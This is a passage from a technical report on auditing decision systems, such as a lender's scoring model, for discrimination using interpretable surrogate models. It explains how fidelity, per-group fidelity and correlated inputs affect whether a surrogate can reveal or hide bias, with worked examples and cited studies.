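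Tan and colleagues demonstrated this on a function they wrote themselves. When the function was a plain sum of curves, the surrogate's typical error against the network was about 0.08. Adding three interactions raised the error to 0.35. One was the product x₁x₂, which did not show up in the curve for x₂ because x₁ was spread evenly around zero. Another was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, which averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃. This put a sharp peak in the curve for x₄, although x₄ had no such effect on its own. An interaction can therefore be missing from the graphs or look like the separate effect of a single input.

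The auditor's choice of curve also matters. Smooth curves are easier to read, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that smoothing can hide a real jump, such as one in mortality near retirement age. It suggests a smooth curve for age plus a separate yes-or-no term around retirement. In a study of generalized additive models (GAMs), *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a sharper case in intensive-care records. Hospitals had rarely measured one indicator of lung function in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The risk of death therefore dropped steeply at exactly 332. Curves built from small trees showed the drop, but a smooth spline missed it and was distorted between 300 and 600. Auditors of lending have a similar reason to look for jumps at filled-in values, since missing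 records may be more common in one group than another.

### When shorter means blind

An additive model of 40 inputs has 40 graphs, and an auditor who keeps only the important ones can miss effects of race and sex. Chang and colleagues showed this by fitting two additive models to records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict reoffending. One algorithm updated each input's graph in turn, while the other always updated the graph that reduced the error most. The models' overall log losses were 0.586 and 0.589, a difference of half a percent. The first model showed clear effects of race and sex, but the second showed almost none because it had attributed what they could explain to stronger inputs correlated with them.

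The second model's loss was 6.5% higher than the first's for Asian defendants and no higher for white ones. The figure for Asian defendants is uncertain because there were only 31 of them, but the pattern was similar in census data on 32,561 people, where the loss rose by 5% overall and by 19% for the smallest racial category. These models predicted outcomes and were not surrogates, but an auditor who fits a surrogate with the same algorithm should expect it to favor strong inputs too. Chang and colleagues recommend using the model with all inputs to look for bias.

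Automatic selection can remove an interaction before anyone has looked for it. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) presents a procedure that turns an insurer's black box into a readable pricing table. It calculates the black box's average output at each value of an input, then merges values with similar averages, subject to a penalty on the number of groups. If all the values end up in one group, the input drops out. The results for two portfolios are what an auditor would want. In one motor insurance portfolio, the procedure dropped the driver's sex, and a separate method found that sex had a negligible effect in the black box too for three sample drivers. In another portfolio, it kept sex, with predicted claims 72% higher for women than for men.

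However, the procedure considers interactions only between inputs kept in the first step. In f = x + 0.25sz, the average output is the same for both groups and for both districts, so the procedure would drop group and district and never examine their interaction. An auditor can avoid this by always keeping protected attributes and likely proxies in the first step.

### Short decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by one yes-or-no question at a time, and later questions can depend on earlier answers, which makes interactions easy to express. For example, "Is the applicant new to the address?" followed by "Is the postcode on this list?" would reproduce the lender's hidden rule. Trees handle gradual effects poorly because they can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. The more serious weakness for an audit is that a short tree has room for only a few questions, and the algorithm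 chooses them by how much they improve the overall fit.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. Half of each group has high pay. The system approves only the high-paid members of A, so it approves 35 people. To choose the first question, a standard decision-tree algorithm calculates the Gini impurity of each branch a question would create, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in the branch who are approved. Impurity is 0 when everyone in the branch gets the same decision and 0.5 when the branch is evenly mixed. The algorithm averages the impurities of each question's branches, weighted by branch size, and picks the question with the lowest average.

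If the tree asks about pay, 35 of the 50 high-paid applicants are approved and none of the others:

$$0.5\times 2(0.7)(0.3)+0.5\times 0=0.21$$

If it asks about group, half of A are approved and nobody in B:

$$0.7\times 2(0.5)(0.5)+0.3\times 0=0.35$$

The algorithm chooses pay. A tree with that one question approves everyone on high pay, and it agrees with the system on 85 of the 100 decisions. It is wrong only about the 15 high-paid members of B. In the surrogate, both groups have an approval rate of 50%. In the system, the rates are 50% and zero. (The auditor would notice at once on checking fidelity by group, which is 100% for A and 50% for B.)

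More generally, let a be the share of applicants in group A and h the share with high pay, independent of each other. The impurity is 2ah(1 − a) after splitting on pay and 2ah(1 − h) after splitting on group. The tree therefore splits on pay whenever B's share of applicants is smaller than the share with low pay. The system requires both high pay and membership in group A, but the tree splits on whichever condition excludes more people. A short tree is therefore less likely to include group membership when group B is smaller.

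Here, a tree that splits on pay and then on group matches all 100 decisions, but extra depth doesn't always help this much. A tree can also represent the interaction in f = x + 0.25sz, but the usual algorithm, which chooses one split at a time, will find it only by chance. Splitting on group leaves the same average score on both sides, and so does splitting on district. Neither split improves the fit, so the algorithm keeps dividing applicants by x.

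The results of State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, show how much a tree's depth can change an audit's answer. They fitted surrogate trees to an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among 1,000 people, they counted how many would get a different prediction from the surrogate tree if only their sex changed. They did the same for trees trained directly on the recorded incomes.

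| Maximum depth | Fidelity of surrogate tree | Predictions changed by sex alone, surrogate tree | Predictions changed by sex alone, tree trained on incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 94.0% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

In the trees trained on incomes, adding one level raised the share of people whose prediction changed when only their sex was changed from zero to 11.5%. In the surrogates, that share fell as the trees grew, while fidelity barely changed. Changing race alone made no difference in any of these trees. That is weak evidence about the XGBoost model, since a short tree omits weak effects first and none of these figures came from changing race or sex in the XGBoost model itself.

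Deeper trees are also harder to read. A tree of depth 3 has up to seven questions, and a tree of depth 5 has up to 31. Seven is about the limit that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite for how much people can take in.

Surrogate trees also change with the data used to fit them. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that an explanation based on one may depend more on those particular cases than on the black box. If two questions split the cases almost equally well, a slightly different sample can change which one goes at the top and alter everything below it. An auditor who can query the system can generate more cases at each split until the choice of question stops changing. An auditor with a fixed set of cases can at least refit the tree on random subsets and see whether the questions stay the same.

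### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. The lender's might read, "If the applicant is new to the address and the postcode is on this list, refuse; otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, refuse; otherwise, approve." A list can state a narrow rule in one line, while a tree might have to repeat the same questions on several branches. But no line after the first can be read alone. The second rule applies only to applicants the first did not refuse, and by the tenth rule the reader has to keep nine exceptions in mind. Henckaerts and colleagues cite a user study in which people answered questions faster and more accurately from decision tables than from trees or rules.

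Like trees, rule lists leave out small groups. Auditors usually require each rule to cover a minimum number of cases, to avoid fitting noise. The lender's rule against newcomers decided only 1% of cases, so a minimum of 2% would keep it off the list, however clear it is in the data. Even without a minimum, it may be left out in favor of rules that correct more errors.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

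Yao and colleagues write the choice between a faithful surrogate and a simple one as a single sum to minimise. For scores, and with the set of cases made explicit, it becomes

$$\min_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]+\lambda\cdot \mathrm{size}(g)$$

Here size(g) counts terms, questions or rules, λ is the penalty for each one, and R is the set of cases that the surrogate has to describe. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) calls the extent of R "coverage" and treats it as a third quantity that the auditor can trade against fidelity and size. A surrogate that has to describe fewer cases can be simpler at the same fidelity, or more faithful at the same size.

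The value of λ determines whether the surrogate can show the diluted penalty at all. Adding a term for group and district together would eliminate the surrogate's squared error, but that error is only 0.0056, so if λ is any higher, the best surrogate by this formula leaves the term out. Having ten times as many applicants wouldn't help, because the calculation uses averages.

Reducing coverage helps. If the auditor fits a linear surrogate to the penalised district alone, the group's coefficient is −0.5, the full 10 points. But that surrogate describes only a tenth of the applicants, and the auditor would need to fit one for every district to be sure of including the penalised one.

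Poyiadzi and colleagues show that changing the region a surrogate covers can reverse a finding. They trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points, then fitted straight-line surrogates to its decisions within circles of various sizes around one point. As the circle shrank, accuracy improved and then levelled off, while the coefficient of one input changed from positive to negative, with each sign correct for its own circle. They recommend fitting surrogates at a range of sizes instead of trusting one. An auditor who reports a coefficient should always say which applicants it covers.

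Rule-based surrogates trade off simplicity, precision and coverage. The Anchors method explains one decision with a rule under which the black box would nearly always decide the same way. State and colleagues ran it on the census model and raised the required precision from 80% to 95%. The average rule grew from 1.6 to 2.7 conditions and its actual precision rose from 88.7% to 93.0%, but the share of people it applied to fell from 23% to 17%.

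The best form of surrogate depends on the black box. Henckaerts and colleagues fitted linear surrogates and trees of depth four or less to black boxes that predicted claims in six motor insurance portfolios. The linear surrogates had an average R squared of 0.75, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, while the trees averaged 0.78 and ranged only from 0.74 to 0.88. The linear surrogate did better in four portfolios and the tree in two, which they attributed to trees concentrating on interactions and linear models on separate effects. Their own pricing tables, which combine both kinds of effect, averaged 0.90, even though they had fitted the tables to actual claims and used the black box only to choose the groupings and interactions. An auditor can fit both a linear model and a tree with little effort. If the tree is clearly better, the system probably contains interactions or sharp thresholds that the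 linear model has missed.

### When more terms or more depth are worth it

Adding terms for pairs of inputs sometimes makes a surrogate clearly more accurate. When Tan and colleagues did this for a model of hourly demand for rental bikes, the surrogate's error in predicting actual rentals fell from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network itself. One important pair was time of day and whether it was a working day. Demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday at weekends, so a single curve for time of day describes neither. A graph with two curves, one for each kind of day, is almost as easy to read.

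Instead of adding terms, an auditor can split the population. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested trees with a linear model at the end of each branch instead of a single value. One split on group exactly reproduces f = x + 0.25sz, the function with the vanishing interaction, because the district's coefficient can be 0.25 on one side and −0.25 on the other. An algorithm that tries every split will find this one.

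The benefit of further splits depends on whether the interaction is abrupt or gradual. In one simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the black box had different straight-line effects in four distinct subgroups. Two of the four algorithms they compared, SLIM and GUIDE, used four regions every time at the settings reported. The other two tended to split on the wrong input and needed many more regions. In another simulation, the effect of one input changed gradually with another. A linear model with no splits would have had an R squared of 0.85. Two regions raised it to 0.96, and it took about 16 to reach 0.999. Sixteen sets of coefficients are hard to compare, so for gradual interactions Herbinger and colleagues advise considering an additive model with pairwise terms. Close fits often require surrogates this complex. In Liu and Yang's study, the surrogates that closely matched the stroke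 models had 128 terms.

In a discrimination audit, the gain in fidelity is a poor guide to which terms to add. The term that would expose the diluted penalty raises R squared only from 0.994 to 1, so an auditor who adds terms only for a visible improvement would leave it out. It makes more sense to decide in advance which interactions would matter if they existed, and to include them even if they barely improve the fit. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, but only 19 of them involve a given protected attribute. Each of those 19 turns one curve into two, one per group. It also makes sense to include pairs that involve a likely proxy, such as postcode and time at the address. Pairwise terms can still miss an effect that depends on three inputs together. If the system's output contained 0.25 times the product of group, district and a third balanced, independent input, every pairwise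 term would be zero.

An auditor can check how much a readable surrogate misses by comparing it with a more flexible one, even if the flexible one is too complex to read. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) does this for a language model choosing between options that differ in four attributes. Four attributes are few enough for a lookup table to have a separate entry for every combination, so it can represent any interaction. Replacing the linear surrogate with such a table hardly changed the main results. For example, the attribute that the language model gave as its reason matched the one that drove the surrogate's choice in 61.0% of cases with the linear surrogate and 60.5% with the table. When there are too many inputs for a full table, a random forest can serve instead, as it did for the Chicago Police score. If the flexible surrogate has much higher fidelity, the readable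 one is missing something, but a small gap doesn't rule out an interaction that affects only a few people.

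## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches, overall and for each group

A small shortfall in fidelity can hide more or less bias, depending on which people the surrogate gets wrong. Mismatches spread evenly over all applicants do little harm, but if they all fall on one small group, the surrogate may be wrong about half of that group and still have an overall fidelity of 95%.

### Two measures, and the cases to compute them on

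The share of matching decisions and R squared apply only to the cases used to calculate them, so the choice of cases matters as much as the choice of formula.

The auditor should compute both measures on cases not used to fit the surrogate, because a deep enough tree can memorise those it was fitted on. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained black boxes on half of each dataset, fitted surrogates on 30%, tuned them on 10% and measured fidelity on the last 10%. An auditor who gets a file from a vendor can skip training the black box and hold back perhaps a fifth of the file, making sure that the held-back cases include enough members of every group.

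The test cases should also resemble the people the audit's conclusion covers. A claim about last year's applicants should be tested on real applicants from that year, weighted if the auditor oversampled some groups. Invented cases are riskier because they can be impossible. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) generated cases by adding random noise to five inputs from census records, and about 73% of them were impossible. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so the noise made at least one of these two inputs negative about three times in four.

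In another test, Burger fitted local surrogates either to cases generated by LIME or to resampled records of real people similar to the person in question. On real people left out of the fitting, the average squared error was 0.017 with LIME's cases and 0.006 with the resampled records. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered. The result is still a good reason to measure fidelity on real cases, whatever the auditor used for fitting.

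The share of matching decisions can be misleadingly high when nearly everyone gets the same decision. If a lender approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95% but reproduces none of the refusals. Poyiadzi and colleagues separately report the percentages of the black box's positive and negative decisions that a surrogate reproduces. In this example, those would be 100% and 0%.

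In Balagopalan and colleagues' data, one black box predicted survival for 96% of intensive-care patients. A short surrogate tree matched its decisions almost equally often for men and women, with a gap of 1.2 percentage points. But the gap between the sexes was 8.1 points in AUROC, which is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random case that the black box flagged above a random case that it did not flag.

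R squared has a built-in baseline because it compares the surrogate with giving everyone the average score. But it depends on how much the scores vary, which can differ between groups. Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 5 points in both groups, but the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in one and 8 in the other. R squared is then 0.94 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. An auditor who reports R squared by group should also give the typical error in points.

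### How much bias high fidelity can hide

Let m stand for the share of a group on which the surrogate and the system disagree, and w for the group's share of all applicants. With two groups, A and B, the overall mismatch is the average of the group mismatches, weighted by size:

$$1-\text{fidelity}=w_A m_A+w_B m_B$$

If B is small, it contributes little to the total even when the surrogate does badly on it.

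Now let D be the approval rate in A minus the approval rate in B, calculated once from the system's decisions and once from the surrogate's. Each mismatch moves a group's count of approvals up or down by one. The system's approval rate in A can therefore differ from the surrogate's by at most the mismatch in A, and the same goes for B. Hence

$$|D_f-D_g|\le m_A+m_B$$

The difference reaches this limit when all the mismatches in A go one way and all those in B go the other.

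If a report gives only the overall fidelity, every mismatch could be in the smaller group. Suppose the lender's surrogate agrees with the system on 8,550 of 9,000 applicants, or 95%. One group has 900 members, and the surrogate approves 60% of them and 60% of everyone else. All 450 mismatches could be members of this group whom the surrogate approves and the system refuses. The surrogate then approves 540 of the 900, but the system approves only 90, or 10%. The system still approves 60% of the other applicants, so it has a 50-point disparity that the surrogate doesn't show.

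The same calculation for other values gives the largest disparity, in percentage points, that a surrogate can hide if it approves 60% of both groups:

| Overall fidelity | Smaller group is 50% of applicants | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 98% | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 10 | 25 | 50 |

Each entry is the overall mismatch divided by the smaller group's share. An ordinary fitting procedure can produce the worst case unintentionally. The one-question tree that ignored group membership had a fidelity of 85%, and group B made up 30% of applicants. The hidden disparity was 50 points, which is exactly the worst case of 0.15/0.30.

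Measuring fidelity for each group puts a tighter limit on how much disparity the surrogate can hide. If the lender's surrogate matches 95% of decisions in both groups, it can hide at most 10 percentage points instead of 50. Equal fidelity in the two groups does not mean that the surrogate gets the disparity right, though. It hides the full 10 points if all its mismatches in group B are approvals of people the system refuses and all its mismatches in group A are refusals of people the system approves.

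The direction of the mismatches settles the matter, and Balagopalan and colleagues prove an exact result about it. In this report's notation, with approvals coded as 1 and refusals as 0, and with a bar for a group's average residual,

$$D_f-D_g=\bar r_A-\bar r_B,\qquad r=f-g$$

For every case, the system's output equals the surrogate's output plus the residual. The same is therefore true of each group's averages, and subtracting group B's averages from group A's gives the formula. The formula also holds for scores. If an auditor publishes the average residual for each group, with its sign, readers can calculate exactly how far the surrogate misstates the raw disparity.

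The limits are most useful to someone who sees only the surrogate and its overall fidelity, such as a judge or a client, because an auditor who has the decisions can measure the disparity directly. They also hold within any subset of applicants, such as a single income band, so an auditor can use them to see how far the surrogate might misstate an adjusted disparity.

### How much a high R squared can hide

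With scores, an unusual treatment of a few people typically appears as a shift. Suppose a surrogate reproduces the system's score perfectly, except that the system adds an amount d to the scores of a share p of people. If nothing in the surrogate's inputs identifies those people, the best it can do is add the average shift, pd, to everybody. The residual is then (1 − p)d for the affected people and −pd for the rest, and the average squared residual is

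$$p(1-p)^2d^2+(1-p)p^2d^2=p(1-p)d^2$$

Dividing by the variance of the scores gives the cost in R squared:

$$\text{loss in }R^2\le\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The loss is smaller if other inputs partly identify the affected people, because the surrogate can then reproduce part of the shift. For a shift of 1 applied to 5% of people, with a variance of 2, the loss is at most 0.05 × 0.95 / 2, or about 0.024, so R squared falls from 1 to no lower than about 0.976. If the score is in log-odds, a shift of 1 multiplies those people's odds by about 2.7.

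An auditor can also start from R squared and calculate the largest average difference that it could hide between a group and everyone else:

$$|D_f-D_g|\le\sqrt{\frac{(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose the lender's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the surrogate has an R squared of 0.95. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the surrogate could miss a difference of 20.5 points, which is enough for the lender to refuse an applicant who would otherwise have scored 80. For a group that makes up 1%, it could miss a difference of 45 points.

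A surrogate can have a high R squared even when the model it imitates has large faults. Liu and Yang planted faults in 24 of their 32 stroke models, including shifts of 1.0 in log-odds for 6% to 13% of patients. The R squared of a mostly additive surrogate still averaged 0.959 and never fell below 0.904.

### Gaps between groups in experiments

These limits describe the worst case. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how closely ordinary surrogates match their black boxes when nobody is trying to conceal anything. They used data on 48,842 people in a census (to predict income above $50,000), 20,427 law students (passing the bar exam), 21,139 intensive-care patients (death) and 6,150 defendants (reoffending). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes. They fitted additive models and short trees as global surrogates, and used LIME and a related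 method, SHAP, to explain single cases. None of the models received the protected attribute, which was race for the students and defendants and sex for the others.

For the neural networks, the worst-matched group fell below the average share of matching decisions by this many percentage points:

| Data | LIME | Additive model | Short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law students | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
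| Intensive care | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendants | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For the logistic regressions, no gap exceeded 3.7 points. The law school data stand out partly because they contain five racial groups of very unequal size, while the other datasets have two each. In most rows the gaps are well short of the worst case, but an auditor could not have distinguished the law school row from the others from average fidelity alone.

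SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups. It divides the black box's output for a case among the inputs, and when all the inputs are included, the parts always add up to that output. Its fidelity on the explained case is therefore always perfect, whatever the group, but this doesn't measure how well the explanation would predict any other case. When Balagopalan and colleagues used fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short, SHAP had gaps too.

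A large fidelity gap does not necessarily distort the measured disparity. For the census network, LIME matched decisions 20.6 points more often for one sex than for the other, but the average residuals on predicted probabilities differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. For the logistic regression on the same data, the fidelity gap was only 2.4 points, but the average residuals differed by 1.9 points. LIME therefore misstated the disparity more for the logistic regression, even though the fidelity gap was much smaller.

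Across the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate, the surrogate matched the black box worst for the largest group in seven and for the smallest group in six. Fitting trees to equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps, and for one black box it widened the gap considerably. Balagopalan and colleagues had more success with LIME. They fitted each surrogate twice, the second time giving extra weight to the cases the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, though some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

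Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes of the fidelity gap between groups by simulating data on 20,000 people and using LIME to explain models trained on it. The gap was at most 1.6 points when they made one group scarce in the black box's training data, but it reached 27.6 points for a neural network when they made an input affect the outcome differently in the two groups. A surrogate without a term for this interaction cannot express it, however many members of the group the auditor adds. That may be why balancing the groups helped so little in the earlier experiments.

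The gaps also appear with other explanation methods and datasets. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six methods on three datasets and found disparities between groups. SHAP was among the methods more likely to show them. This does not contradict SHAP's perfect fidelity on explained cases, because the study also measured other properties, such as stability. In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), each of six methods showed a significant gender disparity in about half or more of the combinations of metric, model and dataset. The figure was 57% for LIME and 59% for SHAP.

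Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggest why surrogates often match the black box less closely for minorities. Members of these groups tend to have combinations of inputs that are rare in the data, or that lie where the black box's output changes quickly, and a straight-line approximation is least accurate for such inputs.

### What the surrogate leaves out

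A surrogate may fail to match the very behavior that makes the system different from a simple formula. Eshbaugh studied this with the linearity score, the R squared of the best linear surrogate against a neural network's outputs. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on a wavy curve, x·sin(x) plus noise. The network fitted the data with an R squared of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01, so the linear surrogate explained none of the variation in the network's outputs.

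The medical insurance network had a linearity score of 0.92, so its surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. That 8% could account for most of the network's advantage of 9 points of R squared over a plain linear model in predicting real costs. The lender's surrogate could miss the rule against newcomers in the same way.

Eshbaugh also tested whether fidelity carries over from one part of a population to another, by training a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes. The network's linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Part of the drop could come from the measure, since R squared falls when outputs vary less, but Eshbaugh attributes it to the network behaving much less linearly there. An auditor who tested a surrogate on middle earners and applied it to the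 poorest would have greatly overestimated how closely it matched the network.

In the other two income ranges, fidelity was a poor guide to accuracy. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. Fidelity was nearly the same in the top tenth, but there the surrogate's error was lower than the network's, at 0.84 compared with 0.93.

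### Why no threshold certifies fairness

The limit on hidden disparity shows that no rule such as "95% fidelity is enough" can work for every group, though clients would like one. Overall fidelity must be at least 99.5% to rule out a hidden disparity of more than 5 points for a group that makes up 10% of applicants. For a group that makes up 1%, it must be at least 99.95%, which a readable surrogate of a complex system is unlikely to reach. A threshold can also be too strict, since the census network shows that a surrogate can match one sex badly and still get the disparity nearly right. Burger finds no universal threshold for accepting an explanation, because the error people can tolerate depends on how they will use the explanation.

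High fidelity doesn't determine which inputs the surrogate relies on either. Burger shuffled the values of some inputs among the cases used to fit local surrogates, which broke the links between inputs. The average squared error on real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the input with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of the explanations, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a fresh sample. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, also concludes that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which inputs matter. In an audit, a surrogate can therefore match the system closely and still give race no weight when the system uses it.

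Even perfect fidelity would not prove that a system is fair, as the Dutch student-grant score showed. A surrogate that matches the system perfectly on the audit sample may also fail to match it on other cases. Popoola and Sheppard outline a proof that a fair system and an unfair one can produce identical explanations if the unfair one behaves fairly on every case the auditor submits. They conclude that explanations fitted from the outside can never certify fairness. Their proof assumes a system that treats audit queries differently from real applications, so this is less of a concern when the auditor has a file of real past decisions and chose the cases.

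### What to report instead

For each group, the auditor should report the fidelity, the average residual with its sign, and the number of test cases, because estimates from small groups are uncertain. If the surrogate matches 95% of decisions in a group with 300 test cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. With 30 cases, it is roughly 8 points, which is too wide to show that the surrogate matches closely for that group.

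Figures for each sex and each ethnic group can still hide a problem in a combination of the two. Suppose 1,000 test cases divide equally into four combinations, and every mismatch is a person whom the surrogate approves and the system refuses:

| Matching decisions | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 225 of 250 (90%) | 250 of 250 (100%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Majority | 250 of 250 (100%) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
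| All | 475 of 500 (95%) | 475 of 500 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |

Fidelity is 95% for women, men, the minority and the majority, and the average residual is the same in all four groups. Yet the surrogate misses 10-point disadvantages for the minority among women and for the majority among men. Popoola and Sheppard therefore urge auditors to test combinations of groups. Balagopalan and colleagues left combinations out because they had too few cases, as most auditors will. It makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, oversample them, and report which were too small to test.

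Fidelity near the decision cut-off should be reported separately. With an R squared of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 20 points in the lender's scores, the surrogate's typical error is about 4.5 points. An error of that size is unlikely to change the surrogate's decision for an applicant who scores 90, but it often does for one who scores 61, close to the cut-off. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 applicants score within 5 points of the cut-off and all 450 mismatches are among them. Fidelity is then 95% overall but only 50% for these 900 applicants.

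Burger measured this effect with a neural network that separated two crescent-shaped clusters of points. Burger fitted a surrogate around each of 50 points where the network was almost exactly undecided. The average squared error in the predicted probability was 0.109 close to these points and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The overall error was lower because only about 4% of the test cases lay close to the chosen points. The surrogates' squared error was 74% lower than that of a constant prediction overall, but only 26% lower close to the chosen points. At the chosen points, their predicted probabilities were off by 19 percentage points on average.

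Groups can differ in the share of members who score near the cut-off. If 30% of one group and 10% of another score within 5 points of it, similar errors in the surrogate's scores will produce about three times as many wrong decisions in the first group. The auditor should therefore also measure fidelity near the cut-off for each group. Where that fidelity is low, the system's recorded decisions are a better guide than the surrogate to how the system treats borderline applicants.

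## Reading the surrogate when inputs are correlated

Suppose the lender's surrogate matches the vendor's system on all 9,000 applicants, and the auditor finds that the surrogate deducts points for a certain postcode but not for ethnicity. The system may still use different inputs, because when two inputs carry the same information, a surrogate can reproduce the system's outputs from one that the system ignores.

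### Two inputs that always agree

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example that has only two inputs. People think the system should use x₁ and should not use x₂, and in the data the two are always equal. The system and the surrogate are

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

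Because x₁ equals x₂ in every case, f and g always give the same answer. Fidelity is 100% and every residual is zero, even though the system uses only the forbidden input and the surrogate only the permitted one.

If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data and the system subtracts x₂ from a score, a surrogate that subtracts ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits perfectly for any value of a. The fitting method then determines a. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, gives each input half the weight. A decision tree uses one input and ignores the other, often depending on the order of the columns in the file. An auditor who finds no weight on x₂ therefore can't conclude that the system ignores it, because the fitting method may be the only reason the weight is zero.

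If two inputs always vary together in a population, collecting more cases from it won't show which one the system uses. This matters when the population changes. Suppose that all of a lender's applicants from one postcode rent their homes and all its other applicants own theirs. The system penalises the postcode, but a surrogate that penalises renting matches its decisions on every current applicant. If people who rent elsewhere start applying, the surrogate will predict a penalty for them that the system does not impose.

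Real inputs rarely agree perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Let e be the share of decisions that the best readable surrogate gets wrong when it may use every input. Let r be the share that the best model of any complexity gets wrong without the forbidden inputs, and let c be the extra mismatch from making that model readable. Then there is a readable surrogate that leaves out the forbidden inputs and has

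$$\text{fidelity}\ge 1-(e+2r+c)$$

If e and r are both 1% and c is 0.5%, its fidelity is at least 96.5%.

r can be small either because the system hardly uses race or because the other inputs predict race so well that a model doesn't need it. A faithful surrogate could omit race in both cases. The auditor can check the second possibility by trying to predict race from the other inputs. If even a flexible model predicts it badly, a surrogate that matches 99% of decisions without using race is fair evidence that race changes few of them. If the model predicts race well, the same surrogate is very weak evidence of that.

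### One postcode and two correct answers

Correlated inputs also change what a coefficient means. Suppose the system subtracts 1 point from the score of anyone who lives in a certain postcode, where 80% of group B and 20% of group A live. The system never receives group membership, and the groups are the same size and otherwise alike.

An auditor who fits a linear surrogate with group as its only input gets a coefficient of −0.6 for membership of B, because members of B lose 0.8 points on average and members of A lose 0.2. If the auditor adds postcode to the surrogate, the coefficient for group becomes 0, because postcode alone accounts for the penalty.

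Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The −0.6 is how much lower the system scores group B on average, while the 0 shows that it doesn't score two people from the same postcode differently because of their group. An auditor asked about average treatment would give false reassurance by reporting the 0. It would also be wrong to report the −0.6 as proof that the system uses group membership.

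Often the file has only a rough stand-in for the input that matters. Suppose it records the branch where each person applied, which correctly indicates for 90% of people in each group whether they live in the postcode. The coefficient for group then falls between the other two:

| Inputs to the surrogate | Coefficient for group B | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Group | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| Group and branch | −0.28 | 0.70 |
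| Group and postcode | 0 | 1 |

The −0.28 is harder to interpret. It is the part of the postcode penalty that the branch variable does not capture, and it would change if the lender reorganised its branches. In the table, the surrogate with the lowest R squared gives the exact disparity, so fidelity helps little here.

An auditor can keep the perfect surrogate and still see the disparity. For any linear surrogate with coefficients b, the difference between the groups' average scores is the sum, over all inputs, of each coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that input:

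$$\bar g_B-\bar g_A=\sum_j b_j\,(\bar x_{j,B}-\bar x_{j,A})$$

For postcode, this product is −1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.6. One extra column listing the product beside each coefficient shows which heavily weighted inputs also differ between the groups.

Hansen and Loftus show the danger of leaving out the gender column. In their simulated hiring data, experience rises with age at a different rate for each gender, and one of their models predicts interviews from experience alone. A plot of that model's output can show only the effect of experience, because gender isn't an input. A reader would have to know from elsewhere that the two genders accumulate experience at different rates.

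Whether to adjust for postcode depends on which factors are legitimate. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain that leaving out a relevant factor causes omitted-variable bias, while adjusting for an irrelevant one causes included-variable bias. They propose adjusting only for an estimate of whatever the decision is supposed to achieve, then testing how much unmeasured factors could change the result. They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and found that traditional tests for discrimination can mislead.

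For the lender, this would mean comparing applicants with the same estimated risk of default. The adjustment leaves the whole gap of 0.6 if people in the postcode default no more often than anyone else, and removes some of it if they default more often. The method needs a measurable objective, but a lender knows the repayment records only of people it lent to.

### What people conclude when race is missing

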